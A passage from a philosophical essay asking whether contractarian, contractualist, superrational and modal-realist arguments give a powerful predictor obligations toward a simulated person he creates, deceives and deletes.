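The philosopher Joseph Heath developed this into a repeated game, which Arrhenius simplifies. Four people at a time share a cornfield. Each lives for four periods of 20 years, and in every period one person is born and one dies. If *x* of them cooperate, each cooperator gets 2*x* and each defector gets 2*x* + 3. Everyone cooperates until the last period of life, when defecting is safe because nobody can punish it later. If anyone defects earlier, cooperation ends for good. A person who follows this pattern gets 6 in each of the first three periods and 9 in the last, for a total of 27. Someone who defects in the first period gets 7 and then 3 in each later period, for a total of 16.

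Suppose the people in the first period can use a fertiliser that improves their harvest but permanently destroys the soil from the fifth period on. Heath argues that if they used it, they would lose the benefits of cooperation themselves. Nobody would cooperate in the fifth period, so people in the fourth would have no future cooperation to lose and wouldn't cooperate either. The same reasoning applies to the third, second and first periods. Heath concludes that every generation has an effective threat against all earlier ones.

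Arrhenius distrusts this way of reasoning backwards from the end, because similar reasoning seems to prove that a professor can't give a surprise examination next week, though she clearly can. In his main objection, he accepts Heath's method for the sake of argument but supposes that the fertiliser ruins the soil only in the fifth period, so that later people still have something to gain by cooperating. On Arrhenius's payoffs, the youngest person who used the fertiliser ends up with 28 instead of 27, while the next three people to be born get 22 each. One of those three could refuse to cooperate in the fourth period, but would then get at most 14, and another would get at most 17. Because refusing would hurt them more than submitting, nobody has to take their threat to refuse seriously.

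The first generation could also leave the soil just good enough for cooperation to be slightly better than nothing. Or it could make life without cooperation so terrible that its descendants have to cooperate to survive. Arrhenius concludes that contractarians must still tell earlier generations to use up resources whenever doing so can benefit them. He finds it bizarre to apply the idea of a contract to the unborn.

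If Heath's reasoning is sound, Gauthier's chain gives future people some protection, because it rules out destroying the soil for ever. It gives the simulated Ana none, because such a chain works only if each person needs something from the next, and nobody on whom the predictor depends needs anything from her. The inhabitants of a sealed simulation that runs for centuries will have children and grandchildren, but no link in their chain reaches the simulator. There is, however, a counterpart to the last of Arrhenius's cases, in which a simulator makes refusing to work so unpleasant for his engineer that she would gladly accept an hour's rest as her wages. Gauthier's rule against worsening a partner's position would forbid this, but it would do so to protect her bargaining position, and most simulated people have none.

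Reciprocity can also be indirect without any chain of threats. A woman who inherited good soil may feel that she should repay her ancestors by leaving good soil to her descendants. The predictor has benefited from earlier people too, but that does not explain why he should repay them by being kind to Ana. A contractarian would also have to explain why repaying them is in the predictor's interest when nobody can make him do it.

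His reputation might matter more. If people hear that he breaks promises to simulated women, they may stop trusting him. But this gives him a reason to keep those promises only if people find out and take his conduct as a sign of how he would treat them. A man who is ruthless only towards those who can't retaliate could still be a reliable business partner.

### Hubin's duties about future people

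Hubin avoids the problem by denying that we owe anything to future generations. He thinks we have duties of justice concerning them, but that we owe those duties to our contemporaries. He starts with Rawls's idea that just principles are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society. In Hubin's version, the people choosing know which generation they belong to. They also know that people in their society generally care so much about their children that they partly identify with their children's interests.

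Someone in this position would reason that if she turns out to have no children, she will lose little by saving for the next generation. If she turns out to have children she loves, the extra wealth from not saving will not make up for leaving them a barren world. She would therefore agree to save, unless saving would cause severe hardship now. On this reasoning, anyone who ruins the environment treats his contemporaries unjustly by harming the children they care about.

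Hubin says this duty of justice covers only a generation or two, even though those children will care about their own children. The people choosing protect only the interests they will really have, and people don't identify in this way with distant descendants. Beyond those generations, we have a duty of beneficence to promote the conditions for human happiness.

Much of this also applies to copies of living people. If scanning became common, almost anyone might turn out to have been copied. Many people would be horrified to learn that a copy who remembered their childhood and missed their children was in pain, and they could agree to forbid such treatment without giving up much. But a simulated person designed from scratch is not a copy of anyone, so this argument would protect her only if people outside the simulation cared about her for some other reason.

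Even for copies, the duty would be owed to the wrong person. Katz describes a careless driver who injures someone, giving the victim a special standing to resent the driver, demand an apology and sue. If the predictor torments the simulated Ana, then under Hubin's account the original Ana has this standing, even though she may have felt nothing.

Hubin had two reasons for thinking that we don't owe future people anything. He found it hard to make sense of a present obligation to someone who is not yet a person, and he could not see how people whose lives don't overlap could come to have obligations to one another through agreement or mutual benefit. Both reasons exclude people in the year 2300 more clearly than they exclude Ana, because she exists while the predictor is lying to her. However, she has no way to benefit from an exchange with him.

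People could also choose principles without knowing whether they will live inside a simulation or outside one. They would surely protect those inside. Hubin points out a paradox in a similar proposal for future generations. If only generations that will have enough resources for justice to be possible take part, then who takes part depends partly on how much earlier people save, which is what the participants are supposed to decide. Similarly, a rule against prediction runs would prevent the people it was meant to protect from existing. The rule could still have a point, since we can forbid creating a kind of life without identifying anyone who would live it. But people who don't know whether they will be powerless can't bargain from their actual strength, so this approach replaces Gauthier's theory with one that assumes from the start that everybody matters.

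### What the predictor could justify to her

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Under Gauthier's contractarianism, people justify themselves to others to get something from them, whereas contractualists think that a moral person wants to be able to justify herself to others for its own sake. Someone who wants to build a power plant that will leak radiation in the future can ask whether the people it will harm could reasonably object, even though they will never be able to punish her.

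The predictor can ask the same question about Ana. Suppose he proposes a principle that allows people to create, deceive and delete a simulated person whenever this makes a prediction more accurate. The simulated Ana would lose the rest of her life and spend the ten minutes she has acting on a lie. Without the principle, the predictor would have to use a questionnaire and be wrong more often. Her objection is much stronger than his, so he can't justify the principle to her. The comparison would be closer if the prediction were needed to save the original's life, because the original would then have as much at stake as the simulated Ana.

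He might reply that Ana has no complaint, because he would never have created her if he had not planned to delete her. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a similar problem from Derek Parfit. Mary can have a child in winter who will have serious ailments but a life worth living, or a different, healthier child in summer. She chooses winter because a summer birth would be slightly inconvenient. This seems wrong, but the winter child can't say that he would have been better off if she had waited. Contractualists answer that people can object to disrespect as well as harm, though they still need to explain how the disrespect gives the winter child a complaint of his own.

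The same difficulty affects Ana's complaint about being created for a ten-minute life, but not her complaint about being deleted. Once she exists, the predictor can leave her running, and she would be better off if the rest of her life would be good. She can therefore object to the deletion without claiming that she would have preferred never to exist. Whether creating her also gives him special duties, like a parent's, is a separate question.

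Contractualists also compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up. If a simulator wants to rerun a man's 10 hours of pain 1,000 times, the man in each rerun can object to his own 10 hours. The simulator therefore can't justify the reruns, even if he doesn't know whether they contain 1,000 separate experiences. But a contractualist will find it harder than a utilitarian to explain why 1,000 reruns are worse than one.

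### Speaking for those who can't bargain

Scanlon bases people's standing on their capacity to assess reasons and justifications. *Contractualism on animals (1)*, a set of University of Maryland lecture notes, says the basic version of his theory seems to give standing to all rational agents and nobody else. That would include the simulated Ana but not a simulated dog. Scanlon suggests that we could justify our principles to trustees who represent animals. The dog's trustee could then reject a principle that allowed painful experiments on the dog.

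Utilitarians think this is too roundabout. In their view, hurting a dog is wrong simply because the dog suffers. Scanlon can partly agree, since he says his theory covers only what people owe to one another, not all of morality. Ana, unlike a dog, could speak for herself, but the predictor can't consult her about the run without spoiling the prediction. A trustee would have to consider her objections before the run started.

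Gauthier's agreement does not require anyone to speak either. Eggers points out that modern contractarians have a purely hypothetical agreement in mind, so they need not exclude small children or comatose patients just because these people can't expressly consent. We can ask what terms a comatose man would accept. But a contractarian also has to ask what terms everyone else would accept, and a predictor who needs nothing from Ana would not agree to any restraint for her sake. To help people who can't retaliate, we would have to change what the parties to the agreement want.

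In *Artificial Beings Worthy of Moral Consideration in Virtual Environments*, Gualeni (2020) makes a contractualist proposal for the inhabitants of video games and training simulations. He counts a being as worthy of moral consideration if it expresses in some way an interest in continuing to exist. He thinks a world built only for human purposes will harm and frustrate such beings, even without violence. One of his examples is a tennis game whose developers limit the skill of the artificial players so that humans will enjoy playing against them. He also rejects programming such beings to enjoy their limits, which he compares to a lobotomy.

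His solution is to tell these beings what each virtual environment is like and what will happen there, and then let them decide whether to enter and when to leave. This would work well for the tennis players if they had somewhere else to go. It would also give them some power, because developers who wanted opponents for their customers would have to make the game worth playing.

The predictor can't offer Ana these terms. If he told her the truth, he would no longer be testing how she chooses when she believes his story, and if she left the room she would have nowhere to go. Gualeni's proposal requires choices that take effect, so a prediction run can't satisfy it. That is a reason for the predictor not to start the run, but it doesn't permit him to ignore her once he has.

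### The contractarian's best defence

Contractualism assumes that people want to justify themselves to others. If the predictor has no such desire, a contractualist can tell him that he is wronging Ana, but he may not care. A contractarian can fairly say that contractarianism is at least meant to give him a reason. It is less clear that this should decide what he owes Ana. We may be unable to talk a murderer out of killing if he feels no remorse and is certain to escape punishment, but we don't conclude that his victim had no claim to live.

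A contractarian can also argue that the predictor has a reason to treat Ana well that comes from someone other than Ana. *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (Cohen 2016) argues that contractarianism is more inclusive than its critics, and sometimes Gauthier, suggest. Cohen thinks it can justify equal standing for human persons in some respects, and enough standing for many animals to require decent treatment. His earlier paper, *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts* (Cohen 2008), distinguishes primary standing from secondary standing, an idea he takes largely from Christopher Morris. Those who can agree to restrain themselves in return for others' restraint have primary standing. Infants and animals can't do this, but people who care about them may insist on rules to protect them, and others may accept the rules to secure an agreement they need. On Cohen's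 view, infants and animals can gain secondary standing this way, and people can then owe consideration directly to them.

This kind of standing comes in degrees, depending on how many people must respect it, which kinds of treatment it covers and how strict the rules are. Perhaps nobody owes anything to a Gila monster, a venomous lizard, because too few people care about it. If so, torturing one would at most wrong other humans. But people might still forbid destroying the species, because its saliva contains compounds useful for treating diabetes.

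Simulated people could gain protection in the same way. Originals, their families and anyone who finds the prediction run horrible could insist on rules against it. The predictor would have reason to agree, because he needs these people to sell him electricity and leave his property alone. He would then owe Ana decent treatment even though she could give him nothing. Cohen expects human beings to favour themselves over animals when making such rules, and people outside simulations might well favour themselves over those inside. Cohen also allows that the rules can change as people and their circumstances change, so simulated people might gain better protection later.

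Secondary standing is much better for Ana than being left to the predictor's mercy, but it fits her badly. Cohen introduces it for beings that can't make and keep agreements. Ana can do both, and the original, who has the same abilities, has primary standing. The simulated Ana has lower standing only because the predictor controls the computer. Her protection would also depend on how other people felt about her. If they lost interest and dropped the rules, the predictor would no longer wrong her by deceiving and deleting her, although she would lose just as much as before.

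Suppose everyone outside the simulation has died except one man, who has a computer full of simulated people. Nobody is left to bargain with him on their behalf. On Cohen's account, he could torture them all without wronging anyone, unless he can have reason to cooperate with people he will never meet, as some decision theorists think.

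## Can cooperation without contact create obligations to them?

The last man outside the simulation has nobody to bargain with or fear. But if the universe is large enough, it probably contains other people who reason as he does and are also deciding how to treat someone at their mercy. Although he can't affect them, some decision theorists think his choice is evidence about theirs, and that this gives him a reason to be kind.

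### Hofstadter's letter

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes a letter he sent to twenty friends. Each friend had to answer C for "cooperate" or D for "defect" without consulting anyone, and Hofstadter then paired each answer with the other nineteen. If both players chose C, they got $3 each, and if both chose D, they got $1 each. If their answers differed, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing.

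This is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the others do, a player earns more by defecting, but if all twenty defect they get $19 each, and if all twenty cooperate they get $57 each. Hofstadter thought rational players should cooperate. If there is a rational answer, he argued, every rational person will reach it, just as two schoolchildren in different states will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. So the players will either all cooperate or all defect, and everyone prefers that all cooperate. He called people "superrational" if they reason this way and rely on one another to do the same.

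Hofstadter answered the objection that superrational cooperation sounds like voodoo by pointing out that nothing has to travel between the players. A schoolgirl who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 will also change her mind about what other pupils wrote for the same problem, but she won't think their answers have changed. Gauthier's prisoner needs a good reason to think the other prisoner has committed to silence, and a superrational player's own thinking gives her that reason.

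Fourteen of the friends defected and got $43 each, and the six who cooperated got $15 each. One cooperator had flipped a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector. A husband and wife who had both received the letter gave opposite answers. Hofstadter was disappointed in his friends, but the result also counts against his premise. The bright people he had chosen did not all reason their way to the same answer, so each player's choice was at best weak evidence about the others'.

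### Helping someone who can't help back

Unlike the simulated Ana and the predictor, Hofstadter's players can all benefit one another. In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher argued that we should act as we would want others in relevantly similar positions to act, even towards people who can't return the favour. Oesterheld reports in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that Drescher calls this "subjunctive reciprocity" and regards it as the basis of morality.

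Oesterheld illustrates the idea with a "donation ladder", a long list of people who each choose between taking $2 and giving $5 to the next person down. They all think alike, care only about their own money and don't know their positions. Nobody can reward the person above her. But if one of them gives, the person above her has probably reasoned the same way and given too, so she can expect to get $5 instead of $2.

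The ladder could also be one of power. In another of Oesterheld's examples, an advanced civilisation discovers a primitive one and could easily destroy it for its resources. The advanced civilisation's leaders don't know whether a still stronger civilisation will discover them, and sparing the weaker one makes it more likely that the stronger one would spare them. Oesterheld says simulators and simulated beings stand in a similar relation. If the predictor might be living in a simulation himself, being kind to Ana would be evidence that his own simulator will treat him kindly. Paul Almond, whom Oesterheld quotes, suggests that a civilisation could run many simulations with a pleasant afterlife to make it more likely that it is itself in such a simulation.

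Oesterheld's main proposal covers the whole universe, or many universes if they exist. Suppose a woman cares only about preventing suffering, and her world has little suffering left. She could reduce it slightly further or, with the same resources, do a great deal for what distant strangers value, such as art. One of those strangers may live in a world full of art and misery, and face the opposite choice. If they think alike, either one who chooses to help should expect the other to do the same. Oesterheld concludes that all such cooperators should pursue a weighted compromise between their values.

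### When helping pays

Suppose the predictor loses 1 unit of whatever he values by helping someone, and would gain 3 units from being helped. Somewhere there is a similar agent who could help him. Let *q* be the probability that this agent helps him given that he helps, minus the probability given that he doesn't. If those probabilities are 80% and 20%, *q* is 0.6.

His expected gain from helping is 3*q* − 1, which is positive when *q* is more than a third. When *q* is 0.6, he gains 0.8 on average. If the two probabilities were 60% and 40%, *q* would be 0.2 and he would lose 0.4 on average.

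If several agents could help him, he adds up their expected contributions. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, help from each is worth 3 units to him, and his helping makes each one a tenth of a percentage point more likely to help. He can then expect to gain 1,000 × 3 × 0.001 = 3 units by giving up 1. This is why Oesterheld's argument needs a vast universe. If our cooperation makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators.

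The Ana in the replay makes a wholly idle choice, so her help is worth 0 to everyone. She adds 0 × *q* to the sum, which is zero even if she reasons exactly as the predictor does. The Ana in the prediction run can win $1,000,000 for the original, so she would add to the original's sum if the original were deciding how to treat her. She still adds nothing to the predictor's sum, because he learns what he wants to know whichever way she chooses.

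Helping Ana could still benefit the predictor, because the people on the ladder don't help those who help them. But the predictor's reason to help her would come entirely from other agents, and those agents may be choosing a narrower policy, perhaps helping only beings whose own cooperation benefits someone.

Oesterheld accepts one exclusion of this kind. He says superrational cooperators lose nothing by excluding everyone who doesn't reason superrationally, since each cooperator knows the exclusion will never apply to her. He warns against going further. A player called Dennis would do best if everyone except him cooperated, but the players who think like him will each make an exception for themselves instead. Similarly, if the predictor looks for a rule that happens to favour him, stronger agents are probably doing the same.

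Whether the wholly idle are safe from exclusion therefore depends on what the agents know. If any of them might be in a replay, a rule against helping the idle is as risky as Dennis's. If they are all sure that their choices have effects, they can adopt the rule without risk to themselves.

### How much does one choice reveal?

A causal decision theorist will say that *q* is irrelevant. The predictor can't cause a distant agent to do anything, so his choice won't affect whether that agent helps, and he might as well avoid the burden of helping. Fourny (2017) connects this disagreement with game theory. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem fits the standard assumption, associated with John Nash, that an agent's choice is independent of the past, while one-boxing fits an alternative approach that drops this assumption.

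No experiment can settle whether it is rational to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself. If a woman plays against her copy and both cooperate, a superrationalist will say that her reasoning worked, while a causal theorist will say that she would have earned more by defecting, because her copy was going to cooperate anyway.

Causal theorists accept part of the argument. A woman who will be copied tomorrow can affect how her copy thinks by committing herself today, so even on their theory she should commit to cooperating with it. This could help simulated copies whose originals made such a commitment before the scan. It does not apply to relations between the predictor and strangers in another galaxy.

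People who reject causal decision theory also need to know which correlations to rely on. Oesterheld discusses Yudkowsky's imaginary study in which people who chew gum are much more likely to die of throat abscesses. A gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses, and gum slightly protects people whether or not they have the gene, so they should obviously chew it despite the correlation. Oesterheld answers that superrationality relies on a different sort of correlation, which exists because two agents work through the same reasoning.

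That makes similarity of reasoning crucial, and it is hard to measure. Oesterheld compares the problem to finding the maxim, or general principle, behind an action in Kant's ethics, which nobody seems to know exactly how to do. The predictor might describe his decision as being about how scientists should run prediction experiments. Other scientists who face that decision have no power over him, so their choices can't help him. If he describes it as being about how the strong should treat the weak, the similar agents include some who might have power over him. The correct description depends on the reasoning that actually moves him, not on which description he prefers. If he treats Ana well only because he finds her charming, his kindness is weak evidence of how a stronger agent would treat him.

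Some evidence suggests that people reason superrationally in ordinary life. Oesterheld cites an experiment by Shafir and Tversky in which 97% of players defected when they knew the other player had defected, 84% when they knew she had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know. That would make sense if players took their own choice as evidence about the other player's unknown choice, although the usual explanation is that they were being irrational. Oesterheld doubts that most people have strong intuitions of this sort. He also thinks that ordinary cooperation matters more on Earth, where people usually meet again and can reward or punish one another.

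### Agreeing before anyone knows her place

The powerless do better under Rawls's idea of choosing principles without knowing one's own place. Suppose nobody knows yet whether they will be strong or weak, but everyone has a 1% chance of being weak. They consider a pact under which each strong person gives up 1 unit and each weak person gains 1,000.

| Position | Chance | Change under the pact |
|---|---|---|
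| Strong | 99% | −1 |
| Weak | 1% | +1,000 |
| Average for someone who doesn't know | | +9.01 |

A purely selfish person would sign the pact whenever her chance of being weak was more than 1 in 1,001. The weak don't have to do anything in return, so it can cover even the Ana in the replay.

In *The Invisible Nation*, Scott Alexander uses agreements like this to try to derive morality from bargaining. He imagines an "Economists' Paradise", in which people make every agreement that would benefit them all and always keep their word. Suppose a runaway trolley threatens ten people on one track, and the driver could divert it to a track with one person on it. If the eleven don't know who will be where, they would all agree in advance that she should divert it, because each would then have a 91% chance of surviving instead of 9%.

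He then considers a school in which Jocks bully Nerds. If the Nerds have money or can mend computers, they can bargain with the Jocks to stop. If they have nothing the Jocks want, Alexander suggests going to the children when they are two years old and don't know which group they will belong to. They would all sign a pact against bullying. But if white children bully black children, the white two-year-olds already know that they are white, so Alexander instead asks the children in the womb, where it is too dark to see their skin color.

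His joke raises a real difficulty. To get the strong to agree, he has to take away more and more of what they know, and without some limit the method can justify almost anything. He points out that an unborn child can't rule out a world where Lizardmen rule and torture every human who didn't promise to create Lizardmen if none existed. By this reasoning, people in a world without Lizardmen ought to create some.

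The result also depends on who takes part. In a comment, Carl Shulman objects to Alexander's reason for leaving out people who might never exist, which was that if he didn't exist, he would have no desire to exist. Shulman gives the same argument to an aristocrat, who says he would have no desire for power and luxury if he didn't already have them, and so sees no need to invite the peasants. Alexander replies that he would want riches if he were poor. Ana likewise wants to go on living, so Alexander's reason for leaving out people who might never exist doesn't apply to her. But the predictor could still refuse to consider her place by saying, like the white two-year-olds, that he was never going to be the one inside the computer.

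### Why would the strong keep the bargain?

The predictor, who believes he is strong, can ask why he should give up anything now. Oesterheld's best answer comes from a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which an imaginary being, Omega, flips a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Committing to pay before the flip is worth $4,950 on average, but once the coin has landed tails, paying just costs you $100.

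An updateless agent pays anyway, because she would have committed to paying before the coin toss. If the predictor is also updateless, he can treat his own strength as the outcome of a coin toss and keep the pact for the same reason.

Oesterheld shows that people on the donation ladder can all end up giving nothing if they know their positions and are not updateless. The first person has nobody above her, so she keeps her $2. The second realises this and keeps hers, and so on down the list. A selfish agent who is certain she is at the top has no reason to give unless she was already committed.

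Hofstadter discusses a similar temptation. Twenty people can each claim a billion dollars, but nobody gets anything if more than one person claims it. He recommends that each person roll a twenty-sided die and claim only if one particular number comes up. Someone whose roll fails may wonder why she shouldn't claim anyway. Hofstadter answers that if she does, she never really decided to abide by the die. He is right about what deciding involves, but that gives her no reason to make that decision in the first place.

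Oesterheld defends updatelessness mainly by pointing out that an agent who had always reasoned well would have committed herself before she learned the bad news. This argument works best when she really was uncertain. The coin in Omega's game could have landed either way, and Omega really does pay people who would have handed over the $100. It is less clear that the predictor could ever have turned out to be the simulated Ana. Oesterheld mentions other defences of updatelessness but considers them complicated and not well established. Without one of those defences, the predictor can admit that he would have signed the pact if he had been ignorant, but deny that this binds him now.

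### Norms and tests

Agents who never meet might not need to strike particular bargains. Each could ask which general rules other thoughtful agents would endorse, and follow those. A rule against entering someone's home or body without consent is a good candidate, because skins, walls and borders are easy to recognise and most creatures that survive have an interest in protecting their own. Agents could find such rules by ordinary moral reflection, without simulating one another, but they could still disobey them. The rule about consent is also hard to apply to Ana, because the predictor can answer her complaint that he crossed a boundary by tampering with her beliefs by saying that she has been inside his computer the whole time.

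*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, an online post from 2025, offers the strong a more direct incentive to be kind. It proposes that we, or our descendants, simulate powerful beings who wrongly believe that they rule their universe. We would edit their thoughts so that even mathematics and logic seemed to confirm the belief. We would then give those who were kind to weaker beings more resources in our world than those who were cruel. If enough civilisations ran such tests, any ruler would have to consider that it might be in one. The post suggests that spending 0.0000001% of the universe on kindness would then be worthwhile.

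A ruler can gain on average even if it is very unlikely to be in a test. That percentage is one part in a billion, so a one-in-a-billion chance of being in a test would be enough if passing more than doubled the ruler's resources.

It is hard to know what the testers would reward. One reader asks why they shouldn't be crystal people who want rulers to leave rocks unbroken, or beings who want rulers to create new creatures instead of sparing existing ones. The author replies that a ruler could be kind to all weaker agents at once, since the universe has plenty of room, and that beings who love others' misery rarely evolve. The reader answers that beings from a world with a different logic need not have evolved. Another reader sees no reason for a normal powerful civilisation to run these tests at all. The author concedes that the chance of being in one is very remote, but thinks it is enough.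 But if a ruler can't tell whether kindness or cruelty is more likely to be rewarded, even an enormous reward gives it no reason to choose kindness.

The post also says that if a ruler in a test decides to torture people, the testers will replace the victims with actors. Cruelty would therefore have real victims only in worlds where no one is testing the ruler or rewarding kindness.

### To whom would the strong owe it?

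Even if all these arguments succeed and the predictor has a good reason to treat Ana well, doing so could still be merely prudent. Oesterheld draws this distinction himself, using the example of an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic because her neighbours punish anyone who doesn't. She has not discovered that Catholicism is true, just as an agent who helps others only to improve his own prospects has not discovered that they matter.

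In another of his examples, twenty sadists think alike and enjoy nothing but torture. Each can either take some time with a slave for himself or give the others more time in total. By superrational reasoning, they should cooperate, and the slaves suffer more as a result. The sadists don't count the slaves' pain, because the slaves have nothing to offer and the sadists are certain that they will never be slaves themselves.

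Superrationality also leaves out beings who plainly matter. Oesterheld mentions young children, animals and the many philosophers who two-box. A causal decision theorist would defect even against her own copy, so cooperators gain nothing by helping her, but nobody thinks this makes it all right to hurt her. For reasons like these, Oesterheld rejects Drescher's view that superrational cooperation is the basis of morality.

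H. A. Prichard would have objected to deriving the predictor's obligations from its interests. According to *Prichard on Moral Obligation* (2014), he held that what we morally ought to do cannot derive from any non-moral "ought". We should keep promises and avoid harming people mainly because we should. If he was right, a calculation of the predictor's interests could at most show that duty and interest happen to coincide. Drescher could answer that this assumes what he denies, but he would still have to explain why Ana in particular could complain if the predictor miscalculated.

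Under Oesterheld's argument, it is hard to see what Ana's complaint would be. If the predictor is cruel to her, he learns something unwelcome about how stronger agents are likely to treat him, but the loss the argument warns him about is his own. Under the pact made in ignorance, she can complain that he is breaking terms they would both have accepted, because she reasons as the original does and so would have signed it too. This is close to the special standing that Katz gives the victim of a careless driver. But she has that standing only if the pact included her place among those a person might occupy. The reason to include her, and not a pebble, is that things can go well or badly for her, and that is already a reason not to hurt her, whether or not anyone would have signed anything.

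Oesterheld's argument might persuade the last man to treat the simulated people in his computer kindly. If he then learned for certain that the universe was small, that nobody else in it reasoned as he did and that nobody was testing him, he would lose that reason to be kind. But torturing them would still make them suffer just as much.

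## Do people in worlds we cannot affect change what we ought to do?

The last man can affect the people in his computer, but not people in a galaxy beyond the reach of any signal. If a woman there is in agony, her pain is as bad as it would be if she lived next door, but it is hard to see what he should do about it. Philosophers generally accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

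For a more familiar example, suppose a jailer starved a prisoner to death in 1650. The prisoner mattered as much as anyone alive today, yet nobody today has a duty to feed him. If we discovered how to send bread to 1650, we would have a reason to send him some, but no such discovery would give us a reason to send bread to a pebble. The prisoner has moral standing, and we have no duty to feed him only because we cannot reach him.

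People can count fully and still make no difference to a decision. Suppose a woman can do either 5 or 3 units of good for the people she can affect. Let *V* be how well things go for everyone else. The totals are 5 + *V* and 3 + *V*, so the first act is better by 2, however large *V* is. But this holds only if *V* is the same whichever act she chooses. On one famous theory, *V* seems to change in a way that cancels out whatever good she does.

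### Adams's question

In *On the Plurality of Worlds*, Lewis (1986) defended modal realism, the view that every way a world could be is a way that some world is. Bricker (2014), in *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds*, explains that each world is an entire cosmos, with no causal, spatial or temporal connection to any other. On Lewis's view, when we call our world "actual", we mean only that it is the one we live in. Nobody lives in two worlds, but each of us has counterparts, people in other worlds who closely resemble us, and what they do is what we could have done.

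Robert Adams had already raised a moral objection to this view in *Theories of Actuality* (1974). He asked what is wrong with bringing about an evil if it will happen in some other world anyway, and he doubted that the theory could give an ethically satisfying answer. His version takes up little more than a paragraph. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every possible good and every possible evil occurs in some world.
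2. Nothing anyone does can change what is possible.
3. So nothing anyone does can change the total amount of good and evil in all the worlds together.
4. The reason to prevent an evil is that there will then be less evil in total.
5. So nobody has a reason to prevent any evil.

Suppose there are only two worlds, and in each a woman is walking past a pond where a child is drowning. Saving the child and walking on are both possible, so one woman must save the child and the other must walk on. If the woman in our world jumps in, the child here lives and the other child drowns. If she walks on, the reverse happens, so one child drowns either way.

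Hardly anyone can accept the conclusion, so anyone who accepts modal realism has to find a false step.

### Lewis on whose evils they are

Lewis rejected the fourth step. A man who wants to survive an operation wants this for himself, not merely for someone like him somewhere. He thought it was futile to want the whole system of worlds to be different, because it could not have been. But what we do and what happens around us still matter to each of us, whereas evils in other worlds, he wrote, "aren't your evils".

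He conceded that the argument threatens an extreme form of utilitarianism, on which morality is only about maximising the total good, wherever it occurs and whoever enjoys it. But most people also care about their own conduct and about particular people, such as the child in front of them, and they can keep doing so whatever happens in other worlds.

In *Robert Adam's Indifference Objection to Lewis' Modal Realism*, philosophy forum contributor sordavie (2004) thinks this reply conflicts with Lewis's account of causation. For Lewis, an act causes a death if the death would not have happened without the act, and what would have happened depends on what happens in the most similar worlds. A woman who wants to avoid causing harm therefore has to take an interest in her counterparts. But she can do so without caring how their lives go, just as someone can study how a drug affected other patients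 solely to decide whether to take it herself.

Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, is troubled by how self-centred the reply sounds. It reminds him of people who respond to poverty abroad by saying that we are responsible only for our own. He is not sure that Lewis meant anything like this, and the reply doesn't depend on it. A surgeon can concentrate on the patient on her table without supposing that patients in other hospitals matter less. If Lewis meant that suffering counts for less because it happens in another world, he would need a further argument, since being unable to reach someone is no evidence that she matters less. Poverty abroad also differs from suffering in other worlds because we can help relieve it, for example by sending money.

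The predictor can't use Lewis's reply to excuse himself. In Lewis's theory, things belong to the same world if they are related in space and time. The computer that runs the simulated Ana is in the predictor's laboratory, so her "simulated world" is part of his world. If she suffers, her suffering takes place in his world and he causes it.

### Heller's drowning children

Mark Heller thought Lewis's reply failed. In *The Immorality of Modal Realism* (2003), he begins with a case that involves no other possible worlds. Roz is on Earth, where a child called Righty is drowning. Lisa is on a distant planet, Faarov, where a child called Lefty is drowning. Each woman is the only person who can save the child near her.

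The two women start in identical brain states, and each woman's decision depends on an electron in her brain. If the electron goes into one spin state, she saves the child, and if it goes into the opposite state, she doesn't. The laws of nature guarantee that the two electrons always end up in opposite states. Roz knows all this, so she knows that if she saves Righty, Lefty will drown, and that if she lets Righty drown, Lisa will save Lefty.

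Heller thinks Roz may have no clear duty to save Righty. Pointing out that Lisa is responsible for what happens on Faarov doesn't help, because that is no comfort to Lefty. Heller argues that modal realism puts everyone in Roz's position all the time, which would sometimes make it permissible to let a child drown when one could easily save her. He is sure that this is never permissible in an ordinary case, so he concludes that modal realism is false.

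His argument depends on Lefty mattering as much as Righty does. If distance made a child matter less, Roz could save the nearer one. Lefty's fate complicates her decision only because it varies with what she does. The fate of a child in an ordinary remote galaxy doesn't vary with anything we do, so it gives us no reason to leave a child in the pond.

Cresswell agrees with nearly everything Heller says about Faarov but denies that other possible worlds are like it. Faarov is a place in our own universe, and it might not have existed. On Lewis's theory, by contrast, saying that something happens in another world just means that it could have happened. The excuse "if I don't save the child, my counterpart will" therefore means "if I don't save the child, I could have done", which is why we blame a woman who walks on. If no counterpart of hers saved the child, she could not have saved it and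 would have done nothing wrong.

Cresswell also shows how someone can have a duty without changing the total. On the account he uses, a woman ought to save the child if one of the worlds open to her in which she does so is better than any in which she doesn't. This account compares individual worlds without adding them up, so it gives the same answer whether the other worlds are real places or only ways of describing what is possible. He admits that Lewis may be unable to explain how a world can be both as real as ours and merely possible. Modal realism would then fail for that reason, not because of the drowning children.

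This defence would not help a simulator either. If people in a running simulation are conscious, they actually exist, and their pain is real rather than merely possible.

It does not help with quantum physics either. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event actually happens in some branch of reality. Pruss (2021) argues that this undercuts the "half of ethics" concerned with consequences, because preventing an evil only changes which branch one inhabits. At most, duties about one's own conduct would remain, and even those might not, depending on what happens to a person when reality branches. One could reply, as Marchal did about infinite universes, that some histories are rarer than others, so throwing a drowning child a rope is worthwhile if she then drowns in a smaller share of them. Pruss could answer that the laws of physics already fix those shares.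 But that would be a form of determinism, and even under determinism, a woman whose character makes it certain that she will rescue a child still saves the child.

### Fischer on whom we may ignore

In 2017 the philosopher Bob Fischer defended Lewis in another way. He accepts that if we consider everyone in every world, it makes no difference which of the two children survives. But he argues that our ordinary moral judgements are only about the people in our own world, so it is true that the woman must jump into the pond when we say so in the ordinary way.

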